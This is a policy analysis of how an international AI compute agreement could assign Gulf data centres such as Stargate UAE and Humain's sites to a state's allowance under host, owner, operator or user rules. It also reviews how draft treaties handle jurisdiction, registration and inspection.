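# Whose allowance counts AI data centres in the Gulf? Assigning compute to states under an international AI agreement

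## The four ways of assigning a data centre to a state

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for customers. In the past few years, researchers have drafted several international agreements to keep the most powerful AI systems within safe bounds, largely by limiting or monitoring compute, the capacity of such chips to run AI calculations. An agreement of this kind might give each state an allowance of compute that it may have or use. It would then need an attribution rule to decide which state's allowance a given piece of compute counts against. If an American company owns, runs and uses a data centre in Texas, every plausible rule would count it against the United States' allowance. In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the builder, operator and tenant of one campus can come from three countries, so different rules can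 count the same campus against different states.

No agreement sets national compute allowances today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals for governing compute were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. A rule's practical effects therefore have to be inferred from drafts, datasets and older treaties.

### Why compute, and in what unit

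Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the easiest of the three to observe and measure, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, drawing on earlier work, because the chips are physical objects housed in data centres that draw megawatts of power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think limits on the chips' use can be verified because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. The chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced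 lithography machines.

These facts are the basis for a method that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls compute accounting. If inspectors can match all large-scale compute to permitted activities, none is left over for forbidden ones. Inspectors could try the same with electricity, but it has far more uses than running AI, so accounting for all of it would be much harder.

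Chips differ widely in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, or about 0.66 of an H100, so 100,000 Trainium2 chips count as roughly 66,000 H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026.

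The H100-equivalent is a crude unit because it is based on chips' on-paper specifications and, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, a chip that excels at one type of task may do much worse at another. An allowance written in this unit would have the same error under any attribution rule, so the error is no reason to prefer one rule to another.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calculates a country's total compute as its stock of AI processors, each weighted by effectiveness, using H100-equivalents or a similar measure. The harder problem is deciding which processors count as that country's.

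### Stocks and flows

An agreement can limit a stock or a flow of compute. The stock is the amount of compute that someone holds on a given date, measured in H100-equivalents. The flow is the number of calculations that someone performs over a period, such as a year or the length of one training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Suppose a campus holds 100,000 H100-equivalents and, as an assumption, keeps them working at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Then

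100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

which over a year comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The stock never changed. The flow could have been anything from zero, with the machines switched off, to two and a half times that figure.

Drafts use both kinds of limit. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. All four forbid training runs above some total, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and two also cap processing speed, which is a limit on stock. The campus just described would exceed the lowest training limit in about three and a half hours. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between FLOP caps, which limit an actor's operations per period, and hardware caps. It notes that people can respond to caps by using their operations more efficiently or by running their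 hardware for longer.

An agreement has to assign compute to states if it limits how much compute each state may have. A ban on training runs above a certain size applies to everyone everywhere, so it doesn't need a rule for this, except perhaps to settle whom to blame for a violation.

### The layers of a data centre

A data centre has at least six layers, which the businesses involved routinely split among themselves, though people speak of it as one thing with one owner.

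The bottom layer is the land and the power supply. The next is the building, with its cooling and wiring. The chips inside often have a different owner from the building, and their ownership can be complicated. Epoch AI, in the notes to its count of chip owners, mentions joint ventures, special purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a single asset) and clusters that serve as collateral for loans. The next layer is operation, which means running the machines and giving customers access to them. The layer above that is tenancy. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers of AI models, rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Tenancies can be stacked, since Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. The top layer is the end customers, the people and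 firms who send questions to a finished AI model and may not know where the answer comes from.

Each layer can belong to a different state. The following campus is invented; it stands in Oman and holds 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Layer | Who holds it | Home state | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | A state utility | Oman | Cut the electricity |
| Building | An infrastructure fund | Norway | End the lease |
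| Chips | A leasing company registered in Ireland, wholly owned by a Japanese bank | Japan, or Ireland | Sell or repossess the chips |
| Operation | A cloud company | United States | Grant or cut off access |
| Tenancy | An AI developer | France | Decide what the chips compute |
| End customers | Businesses that use the developer's model | India | Send queries |

This arrangement is ordinary, and existing law does not settle which state's claim prevails. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two of the recognised grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction. Under the territorial principle, a state may govern what happens on its soil, which favours Oman. Under the nationality principle, it may govern its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, which gives Japan, the United States and France claims too. Several governments can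 therefore hold valid claims over the same machines at once. That is tolerable in ordinary regulation, but an allowance is a numerical limit, so the 100,000 must be counted against some state's total.

### The four rules

Three of the four rules turn on the nationality of a company, so they need a convention for subsidiaries. The simplest is to follow the chain of ownership to the ultimate parent, the company at the top, and to take the state where that company has its headquarters. In the Omani campus this makes the chips Japanese; a convention based on the place of registration would make them Irish. With the ultimate parent as the convention, the rules come down to these tests:

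1. Host rule: a chip counts against the state on whose territory it stands on the day of the count.
2. Owner rule: a chip counts against the home state of whoever holds title to it on the day of the count.
3. Operator rule: a chip counts against the home state of the company that runs it day to day and can grant or cut off access to it.
4. User rule: compute counts against the home state of the company that rents it and decides what it calculates, for as long as the company does so.

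The same 100,000 H100-equivalents thus count against the allowance of Oman, Japan, the United States or France, depending on the rule. None of the rules counts them against Norway or India, although one owns the building and the other gets much of the benefit.

The owner rule is based on title to the chips because the chips do the calculating. A rule based on ownership of the building would count the compute against Norway's allowance even if Norway were, in effect, only housing and cooling the chips. Epoch AI attributes ownership without a strict legal test, and credits some jointly owned compute to the technology company in the venture. That is reasonable for a dataset, but a state facing a penalty would want a firmer test.

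"Operator" is also ambiguous. In their survey of data centres outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues marked a company as an operator if it either ran the site's operations or provided cloud services there. At some sites those will be two companies, one running the physical facility and the other controlling access to the computer systems. Under the test above, the operator is the second company. This test is close to "sovereignty by control", discussed in *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026), which depends on who can administer and access a system, wherever it is located.

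The user rule has the least clear boundary. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run other companies' AI models on their own machines and sell access to them, so the user could be either the cloud company or the model's developer. The developer earns money from the arrangement in some cases, but may be unable to switch the chips to other work. Epoch AI calls the question debatable, follows each developer's own accounting, and says the choice may change its estimates by around 10 to 25 per cent. Under the test above, the cloud company is more likely to count as the user where the developer neither rents the chips nor controls their workload, but a treaty would have to make this explicit.

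### Which rules measure stocks

The host, owner and operator rules measure stocks. On any given day a chip is in one place, somebody owns it, and some company controls access to it, even when it is idle. An agreement could also apply these rules to flows, by metering each chip and counting its operations against the same state's allowance.

Use is different because it happens over time. Suppose the French developer gives up its exclusive lease and the American cloud company sells the Omani campus by the hour. Its 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year (100,000 × 8,760). If French companies buy 60 per cent of them, Indian companies buy 25 per cent and the rest go unsold, the user rule counts about 526 million chip-hours against France and 219 million against India. The remaining 131 million, equal to 15,000 chips idle all year, count against no state, even though a customer could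 start using those chips tomorrow. Measuring use at a single moment would be worse still, since the result at noon might differ from the result at midnight.

So the user rule generally makes sense only for flows, except when leases are long and exclusive. A company that rents a whole campus for years holds something very like a stock. Epoch AI can estimate OpenAI's compute in H100-equivalents partly because OpenAI reportedly rents most of it on long contracts, so it has the same chips from year to year. An agreement could treat such leases as holdings, but it would then need a minimum lease length.

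### What makes a rule a good one

Counting compute against a state's allowance is of little use if that state cannot do anything about the compute, so a rule ought to follow real control. Richardson and colleagues give examples of such control, including the ability to compel access to data, restrict the use of compute or enforce compliance, and distinguish it from a mere legal claim. Location is a partial guide to control. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state can more easily impose its rules on machines within its borders than enforce its laws abroad. However, customers can reach the machines from anywhere, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this caveat about its own ranking of countries by location. Baker and colleagues go further and treat chips scattered over many sites as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

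Inspectors must also be able to check whichever fact the rule uses to assign a data centre. Public evidence is better for some layers than for others. Drawing on Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78 per cent, to an owning company, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of ownership, because the search for facilities covered only large ones, and governments with inspectors would trace more chips to both owners and facilities. Still, ownership can be better documented than location, even though location is the layer most visible to satellites.

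Each chip should also be counted exactly once, with no double counting (counting the same compute against more than one state's allowance) and no gaps, such as the idle chips in the example. Compilers of datasets already face this problem. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists chips by owner or operator and leaves tenants out of the sum, so that a cluster is not counted again under the company renting it. A treaty in which one party counted by territory and another by ownership would have no such safeguard, and the Omani campus could be counted twice or not at all.

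The last test is how easily an owner could change which state a data centre is assigned to without changing who controls the compute. To escape a host rule, the Japanese bank would have to ship its chips out of Oman or build elsewhere in the first place. An owner rule could be easier to escape, because the bank might only have to sell the chips on paper to a friendly company in a state with unused allowance and lease them back immediately.

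## Who owns, operates and rents the Gulf campuses

Two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, lead the largest AI data centre projects in the Gulf. Both rely on American chips, which they need Washington's approval to import, and both have American AI developers among their customers. The table gives the apparent holder of each role, with the company's home state in brackets. "Unclear" means the available announcements, licences and news reports do not settle who holds the role. Sizes are in gigawatts (GW) and megawatts (MW) of power because companies announce data centres that way. Converting power into numbers of chips requires further assumptions.

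| Site | Host | Chip owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | UAE | Probably G42 (UAE) | OpenAI and Oracle (US) | OpenAI (US) |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus, 4 GW | UAE | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly American companies, as planned |
| Microsoft's cloud in the UAE | UAE | Probably Microsoft (US) | Microsoft (US) | Microsoft and its customers |
| Humain's site for xAI, about 500 MW | Saudi Arabia | Unclear, perhaps Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Unclear | xAI (US), as first customer |
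| Neom | Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Unclear | Nebius (Netherlands), as first customer |
| Saudi expansion, 84 MW | Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Unclear | An unnamed American company for 50 MW |

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi. It is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, a 5 GW project that the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. G42 leads the consortium behind the campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), published on the UAE president's website a week after the unveiling, lists six partners in the cluster: G42, the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

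G42 is building Stargate UAE through its company Khazna Data Centres, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (October 2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to a Reuters article that The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Anything G42 owns is therefore Emirati for now.

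The chips probably belong to G42 too. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, lists the chip owner as "G42 (likely)". An American export approval supports this. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says G42 is allowed to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the model planned for the cluster. G42 (2025) presented the approval as speeding up work on Stargate UAE in a November 2025 press release.

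However, Epoch AI's entry also notes that, under the reported export agreements, "G42 and/or Oracle" could acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. If Oracle were the buyer, an owner rule would count the cluster against the United States' allowance. The financing is also unclear. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion and Epoch AI at $37.9 billion, but the launch statement gives no breakdown of who pays and lists no task for SoftBank. A lender or investor could hold the chips through a separate company, as already happens elsewhere in the industry. Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an industry directory entry, lists OpenAI as leasing the site from G42 Cloud, which would fit ownership by G42. But the entry cites no document for the lease and gives an older chip model than the launch statement does, so it is weak evidence.

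According to the launch statement, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle both operate it. OpenAI is also the customer, since G42 says in its release that it is building the cluster "for OpenAI". Oracle may run the machines, as a cloud company normally would, while OpenAI decides what they compute. Or OpenAI might administer part of the system itself, which would make it both operator and user. Either way, a rule that attributes compute to the operator's home state would assign it to the United States, because both companies have their headquarters there.

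G42's part in running the site could matter much more. According to a fuller copy of its release at AI Spectrum India, the deployment of the chips falls under the "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance framework that G42 designed and that is approved under American export guidelines. The release is promotional and does not list the powers G42 has under the framework. If they include deciding who may use the machines, G42 meets part of the operator test, which would give the UAE a claim to be the operator's home state.

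OpenAI may also share the machines with Emirati users. In the launch statement, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, promised that the platform would let every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE connect its data to the most advanced AI models. Most of these bodies would presumably only be end customers. But a ministry that rented a block of chips for its own work would be a user, and that block would count against the UAE under a user rule. The statement does not specify how the capacity would be divided between OpenAI and other users.

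It is uncertain whether any of the Stargate UAE cluster is running yet, and no public announcement had confirmed a start by early December. The launch statement promised the first 200 MW in 2026, and in June TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) still reported that the first phase would start before the end of the year. Epoch AI's entry lists capacity as zero as of 18 November. It projects a 1 December start for the first two buildings, which together make up the 200 MW, but the projection rests on satellite images from November 2025. At that time the buildings looked three to six months behind a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, though they were going up faster. The Ajman site is itself more than a year late and due in December 2026. For the full 1 GW, Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028; in October 2025 Khazna's chief executive gave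 a target of within three years.

A campus's opening date matters less under rules that count chips before they are in use. The UAE's ambassador to the United States has said that the first chips under the two countries' agreement arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Under a host rule, any of those chips not yet installed would already count against the UAE's allowance.

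### How American approvals divide the chips

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the May 2025 agreement allows the UAE to buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia processors a year, with 20 per cent going to G42. At the maximum, G42 would get 100,000 chips a year, and others, chiefly American companies with data centres in the UAE, would get 400,000. These figures come from press reports, and the first permits did not follow the split because they left out G42.

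Stargate UAE is also 20 per cent of the planned campus, which may be a coincidence. One share is of chips and the other is of power, but they would fit an arrangement in which G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE and American companies bring their own to the remaining 4 GW. In *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, Semafor offers some support for this, since it expects American customers to use and sell the computing power from a G42 facility. Those customers could either own the chips or rent them from G42, and an owner rule would treat the two cases differently.

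G42 got its first approval in November 2025, on the same day as Humain. Each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it meets what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), monitors whether they comply. The specific security conditions are not public. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals declined to elaborate on them.

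The latest step is a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Advanced AI chips still need a licence to enter the UAE unless the company receiving them and every end user are on an approved list. Three groups are on it:

1. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
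2. G42 and Core42, a company in the same group.
3. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a UAE-based investment company. The law firm Morgan Lewis' commentary *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that this statement appears only in the rule's introduction, so MGX's transactions still need individual review.

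The list does not specify how many chips each company may receive. G42's reported 20 per cent share may survive as an understanding between the governments, but the list does not enforce it. The list is also not good evidence of ownership. The exemption depends on who receives and uses the chips, so a bank or leasing company could buy them without being listed. The three companies with a main role at Stargate UAE (G42, OpenAI and Oracle) are all listed, but they probably would be whichever of them held title.

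G42's approval is also temporary. Like Core42's, it expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's introduction, both companies will have to apply again if they do not "become U.S. companies" by that date. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase.

G42 appears to be taking the deadline seriously. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report of September 2026 that The Next Web summarised. Another option is to set up a new vehicle in the United States. An article republished by the broker Century adds that G42 has explored raising billions of dollars from outside investors, and quotes an assessment that its plans are at an early stage.

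The form of the deal would decide what happened under an owner rule:

- If one American company bought a majority, G42's ultimate parent would be American. Every chip G42 owned in Abu Dhabi would move from the UAE's allowance to the United States', though nothing at the site need change.
- If several American companies shared the majority, none of them might hold more than half. There would be no obvious ultimate parent, and Sheikh Tahnoun might remain the largest single shareholder.
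- If G42 put its chips into an American subsidiary and kept its Emirati owners, the chips would still be Emirati under the ultimate-parent convention, but American under a convention based on the place of registration.

BIS could accept any or none of these as becoming a US company. Its decision would not bind the parties to a compute agreement, who would need their own definition.

### Microsoft and Amazon in the UAE

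American cloud companies can both own and operate machines in the UAE. Microsoft was one of the first companies to get permission to ship Nvidia's chips there, according to Zuhair's *Forget China*, which cites a Financial Times report. Since July 2026, Microsoft and its subsidiaries have not needed individual licences. When Microsoft brings its own chips and runs them as part of its own cloud, it is both owner and operator, whoever built the data centre, so only the host rule would count the machines against the UAE.

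The user rule would divide them among the home states of Microsoft's many customers. The rule would be much simpler to apply to Stargate UAE, which has one main tenant.

The two kinds of site differ most clearly in who owns the chips, so the reported division of the 500,000 chips matters. If chips arrived in those proportions and each company kept what it imported, an owner rule would count about four in five of them against the United States, even though all of them would be in the UAE.

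Amazon also runs data centres in the country through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Iranian attacks damaged two of them and one in Bahrain in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel that began in February. According to Reuters, AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

### The plan to spread the campus over several sites

Stargate UAE is also a potential target. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video naming it, with a map purporting to show its location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

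Reuters reported in September, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was revising its plans in response. Four of them said that the 5 GW project, originally planned as a single campus of 26 square kilometres, would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences and underground construction. Two of the sources said they were also considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing.

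G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were under continuous review. OpenAI said it was making "good progress". These replies do not really contradict the anonymous sources, two of whom expected the first phase to go ahead on the existing site with some added protection. The move would mainly affect the other 4 GW. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article published six days earlier in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, likewise reported that state-backed companies were still building in Abu Dhabi and had taken steps to protect their workers at the height of the war.

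If the data centres were dispersed within the UAE, their compute would still count towards the UAE's allowance under the host rule. The other three rules could become harder to apply, because each site might have its own landlord, financing and tenants, whereas the original plan was for a single campus led by G42. Inspectors would also have more sites to visit, and a government might be reluctant to let them into a mountain that holds military data.

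### Humain's projects in Saudi Arabia

Humain belongs to the Saudi state, chiefly through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Aramco, the state oil company, reportedly has a 49 per cent stake. If PIF holds the other 51 per cent, it would lose its majority by selling as little as one per cent of Humain to outsiders. Humain could then have no ultimate parent under an owner rule, even though the Saudi state would still control 99 per cent of the shares through PIF and Aramco. To avoid this, the rule would have to treat two bodies under the same state as one owner.

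Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Humain plans to raise an initial $2.5 billion from international and local investors for data centres in Saudi Arabia, and the article republished by Century discusses a possible stock market listing. A small sale of Humain's shares would not change its nationality. Investors could instead put money into separate companies that each hold one data centre and its chips, and foreign investors might own a majority of some of these. The reports do not make clear which form the investment would take.

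Humain's plans are large compared with its known approvals. Semafor reports that the company is targeting 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034, and Humain says construction is on schedule despite the war. It has said that its projects will use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Particle's *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. The November 2025 approval covers less than 6 per cent of those. The July 2026 rule does not help Humain because it applies only to the UAE, though Morgan Lewis expects it to be a template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf states.

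Humain's chief executive told Semafor that its data centres, both existing and under construction, were sold out. If so, they all have customers, but only a few of those customers are known. The American AI developer xAI is the first customer for a data centre of roughly 500 MW. Humain has approval to buy chips, so it may own the ones that xAI uses. But xAI also buys its own chips, and could install them in a building that Humain only powers and cools. The owner rule would count the site against Saudi Arabia if Humain owns the chips, and against the United States if xAI does.

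The first customer at Neom, the new city that Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea, is reportedly Nebius, a cloud company with its headquarters in Amsterdam. This brings in a third state that is neither the host nor the source of the chips. It also adds a layer of tenancy, because Nebius rents computing power to others. If Nebius controlled access to the machines, it would be the operator, and its customers, who might be American or of any other nationality, would be the users. The table lists Nebius as the user only because none of its customers at Neom are known.

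A reported 84 MW expansion in Saudi Arabia has 50 MW set aside for an American customer whose identity is not public. Under a user rule, the customer's nationality is enough to count the 50 MW against the United States. The other 34 MW cannot yet be assigned to anyone. Humain also has a project with AWS. Amazon could own chips there, operate Humain's chips, or do both, and public descriptions of a "partnership" do not specify which.

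Saudi Arabia may also end up with a wider range of tenants than the UAE. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American technology, according to Reuters, while Semafor reports that Saudi Arabia has kept warmer relations with Chinese firms. None of the known customers is Chinese, but a Chinese tenant would complicate attribution because the same machines could count against China under a user rule and against Saudi Arabia or the United States under the others.

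### What the contracts would show

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the terms of private contracts, such as the lease between G42 and OpenAI, if there is a single lease. Its length and exclusivity would determine whether an international agreement could count OpenAI's use of Stargate UAE as a stock. A clause letting G42 take back capacity for Emirati customers would prevent this. Subleases raise the same difficulty, and a tenant may have no duty to tell the host government, or even the landlord, who its own customers are.

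Step-in rights are another unknown. They let a lender, landlord or other party take over a site if the company running it defaults or breaks its contract. These rights can go unused for years, but once someone invokes them, the operator may change within days. Under a rule that assigns compute to the operator's state, the site's compute may then count against a different state's allowance.

The hardest thing to establish from outside is who can switch the machines off. At Stargate UAE, Khazna could presumably do it by cutting the power or the cooling, and Oracle or OpenAI by closing accounts on the system. G42 might be able to do it through its compliance framework. The UAE government could send in the police. The American government can refuse to approve further chips, but it is unknown whether its unpublished licence conditions give it any control over chips already installed. A verifier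 applying an operator rule would have to see the contracts and licence conditions, and perhaps test the access controls on site, before it could say which of these powers was decisive.

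## What draft AI agreements say about whose compute is whose

Contracts could show who owns, runs and rents the machines at Stargate UAE, but a treaty would still have to specify which of those roles determines whose compute it is. The most detailed text to check on this point is a draft that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would ban large training runs everywhere and put nearly all AI chips under inspection by a coalition led by the United States and China. The drafters offer it as an illustration, admit that they are not well versed in international law, and leave many details to unwritten annexes, so a gap in the text may only mean that they had other things to settle first.

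### Who may own and operate chips

Under Article I, only parties may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties are states, so on a literal reading no company could own one. The drafters can't mean this, since their notes let private owners keep their chips. Presumably they mean that the owner and the operator must each belong to a party, but they give no test for which state a company belongs to.

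If the United States had joined and the UAE had not, Oracle and OpenAI could operate the machines at Stargate UAE. But if G42 owns the chips, it would have to sell them or become American for the cluster to comply. Microsoft's own cloud in the UAE would satisfy Article I, because an American company both owns and operates it. Microsoft would probably be unable to send more chips there, however, because Article VI has a presumption of denial for sales and transfers to non-party states and to "entities outside a Party State". The two articles have opposite effects on an American company in a non-party state because Article I's test depends on the company and Article VI's on the destination.

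### Who reports training runs and registers chips

If both states had joined, Article IV would bar each from carrying out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP or permitting "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Each would also have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start, with all the training code and data.

If OpenAI planned such a run in Abu Dhabi, either the United States, as the company's home state, or the UAE, as the host, could report it. The United States would be more likely to get the code from OpenAI. However, inspectors representing the United States and China must approve the run at the training facility, and they would need the UAE's consent to enter the country.

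Article V requires each party to ensure that every cluster "within their jurisdiction" with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents is in a declared facility. The draft gives a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server as an example of a cluster over the limit, so any serious AI data centre in the Gulf would exceed it many times over. Each party must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. It does not have to name an owner, operator or tenant, so it would be good evidence for applying a host rule but of little help in applying the other three rules.

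A party must also give 14 days' notice before it transfers any AI chips, at home or abroad, and the agreement's technical body has to approve the transfer. The clause refers to routing, custody and receipt, which suggests that it covers chips that physically move. Article VI separately requires authorisation for sales. Neither clause would obviously apply to the share sale that G42 has reportedly discussed. Under an owner rule, that sale could make all of G42's chips count as American without anyone selling or transferring a chip.

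### The clauses that depend on territory

Other parts of the draft refer to territory instead of "jurisdiction". Article X covers challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The state where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours, and inspectors may make at most 20 such visits a year in any one party's territory. This quota limits inspections rather than compute, but it follows something like a host rule, since a visit to an American-run site near Abu Dhabi would count towards the UAE's 20.

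Article XV requires a state leaving the agreement to remove all large clusters from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable, during its 12 months' notice. If the UAE left, this would cover Microsoft's clusters there, even if the United States stayed in. If the United States left instead, the requirement would apply only to clusters on its own territory, and American-owned clusters in the UAE could keep running under inspection.

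Scher and colleagues also mention that, as an optional safeguard against withdrawal, parties could place key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if the party that placed it there left. This makes sense only if a data centre in one country can count as another's, and the draft has no rule for when it does.

With both states as parties, the clauses would apply to Stargate UAE roughly as follows.

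| Clause | What it depends on | Which state it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Article I: owning and operating chips | Who owns and who operates them | UAE through G42, if it owns the chips; United States through OpenAI and Oracle |
| Article IV: reporting training runs | Jurisdiction over whoever does the training | United States by nationality; UAE by territory |
| Article V: registering clusters | Jurisdiction over the cluster | UAE by territory; arguably the United States through the operators |
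| Article X: admitting inspectors | Territory | UAE |
| Article XV: removing chips on withdrawal | Territory | The withdrawing state, for chips on its soil |

### Two grounds for jurisdiction

Article II defines 17 terms, but not "jurisdiction", "owner", "operator" or "entity". The text gives conflicting hints about whether jurisdiction extends beyond a state's borders. Article I requires parties to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which would be redundant if jurisdiction ended at the border. But the drafters' notes on Article VIII refer to chips hosted in a particular jurisdiction, as if the word meant a place.

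General international law does not settle which state compute should be assigned to, because a state can base its claim on either territory or nationality. The United States could order Oracle to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi and punish the company at home if it refused, but American officials could not enter the building without the UAE's permission. If Oracle worked through a subsidiary registered in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could treat that subsidiary as Emirati and base its claim on nationality as well as territory.

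If both states registered the same site, the matching serial numbers would reveal the duplicate, and little harm would follow. Conflicting orders would be a bigger problem, for example if the UAE wanted to keep inspectors out of a hall that held military data and the United States wanted to let them in.

The UAE and the United States could also both disclaim Stargate UAE. The UAE might argue that American companies run the machines and that it cannot see what they compute. The United States might answer that the site is on Emirati soil and that the chips belong to an Emirati company. Each argument is a fair reading of the draft. Someone would notice if a campus as famous as Stargate UAE dropped out of the registers, but a few hundred chips that a foreign firm rented in an ordinary commercial building might drop out unnoticed.

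Article XI provides a way to settle such disputes. A party that raises a concern should get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within five days. If this fails, it can turn to the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. The UAE would have no vote on the status of its own data centres. Either Council member could block any reading it disliked, and China would have good reason to insist that American companies cannot escape their duties by building abroad.

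By the drafters' figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit 43 times in five days. Inspectors on site at a declared facility should notice well before then, but there might be no inspectors at a site that both states had disclaimed.

Scher and colleagues address this problem for research. They imagine a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Under Article VIII, no party may assist banned research in any way, including by funding, hosting or supervising it or by supplying the chips. All three states would therefore have broken the agreement, and nobody would need to decide whose research it was. The same method could work for Articles IV and V if the states of the host, owner, operator and user were all responsible for declaring a site. It would not work for an allowance, because the hypothetical Omani campus would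 then count in full against four states.

### Other drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same "own or operate" and "within its jurisdiction" clauses and also leaves "jurisdiction" undefined. The main difference for a Gulf site is who would interpret these clauses. The treaty's Executive Council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by region, and it decides most matters by majority. So a Gulf state could win a seat, and the United States could lose a vote about an American-run campus. The rule on moving chips is looser, since inspectors must have a chance to observe a transfer but need not approve it.

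The main provision of an earlier draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil is a "global compute cap", which applies to individual AI systems rather than to the total compute of a country or the world. States would have to prohibit any system whose development took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate those above 10²¹. Each state would also report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware". The text does not specify whether that means hardware on its territory or hardware that its companies hold anywhere. Under the first reading, the UAE would report Stargate UAE. Under the second, either the UAE or the United States could have to report it, depending on whether "hold" meant owning the chips or running them. Independent evaluators would work within each state's borders, which slightly favours the first reading.

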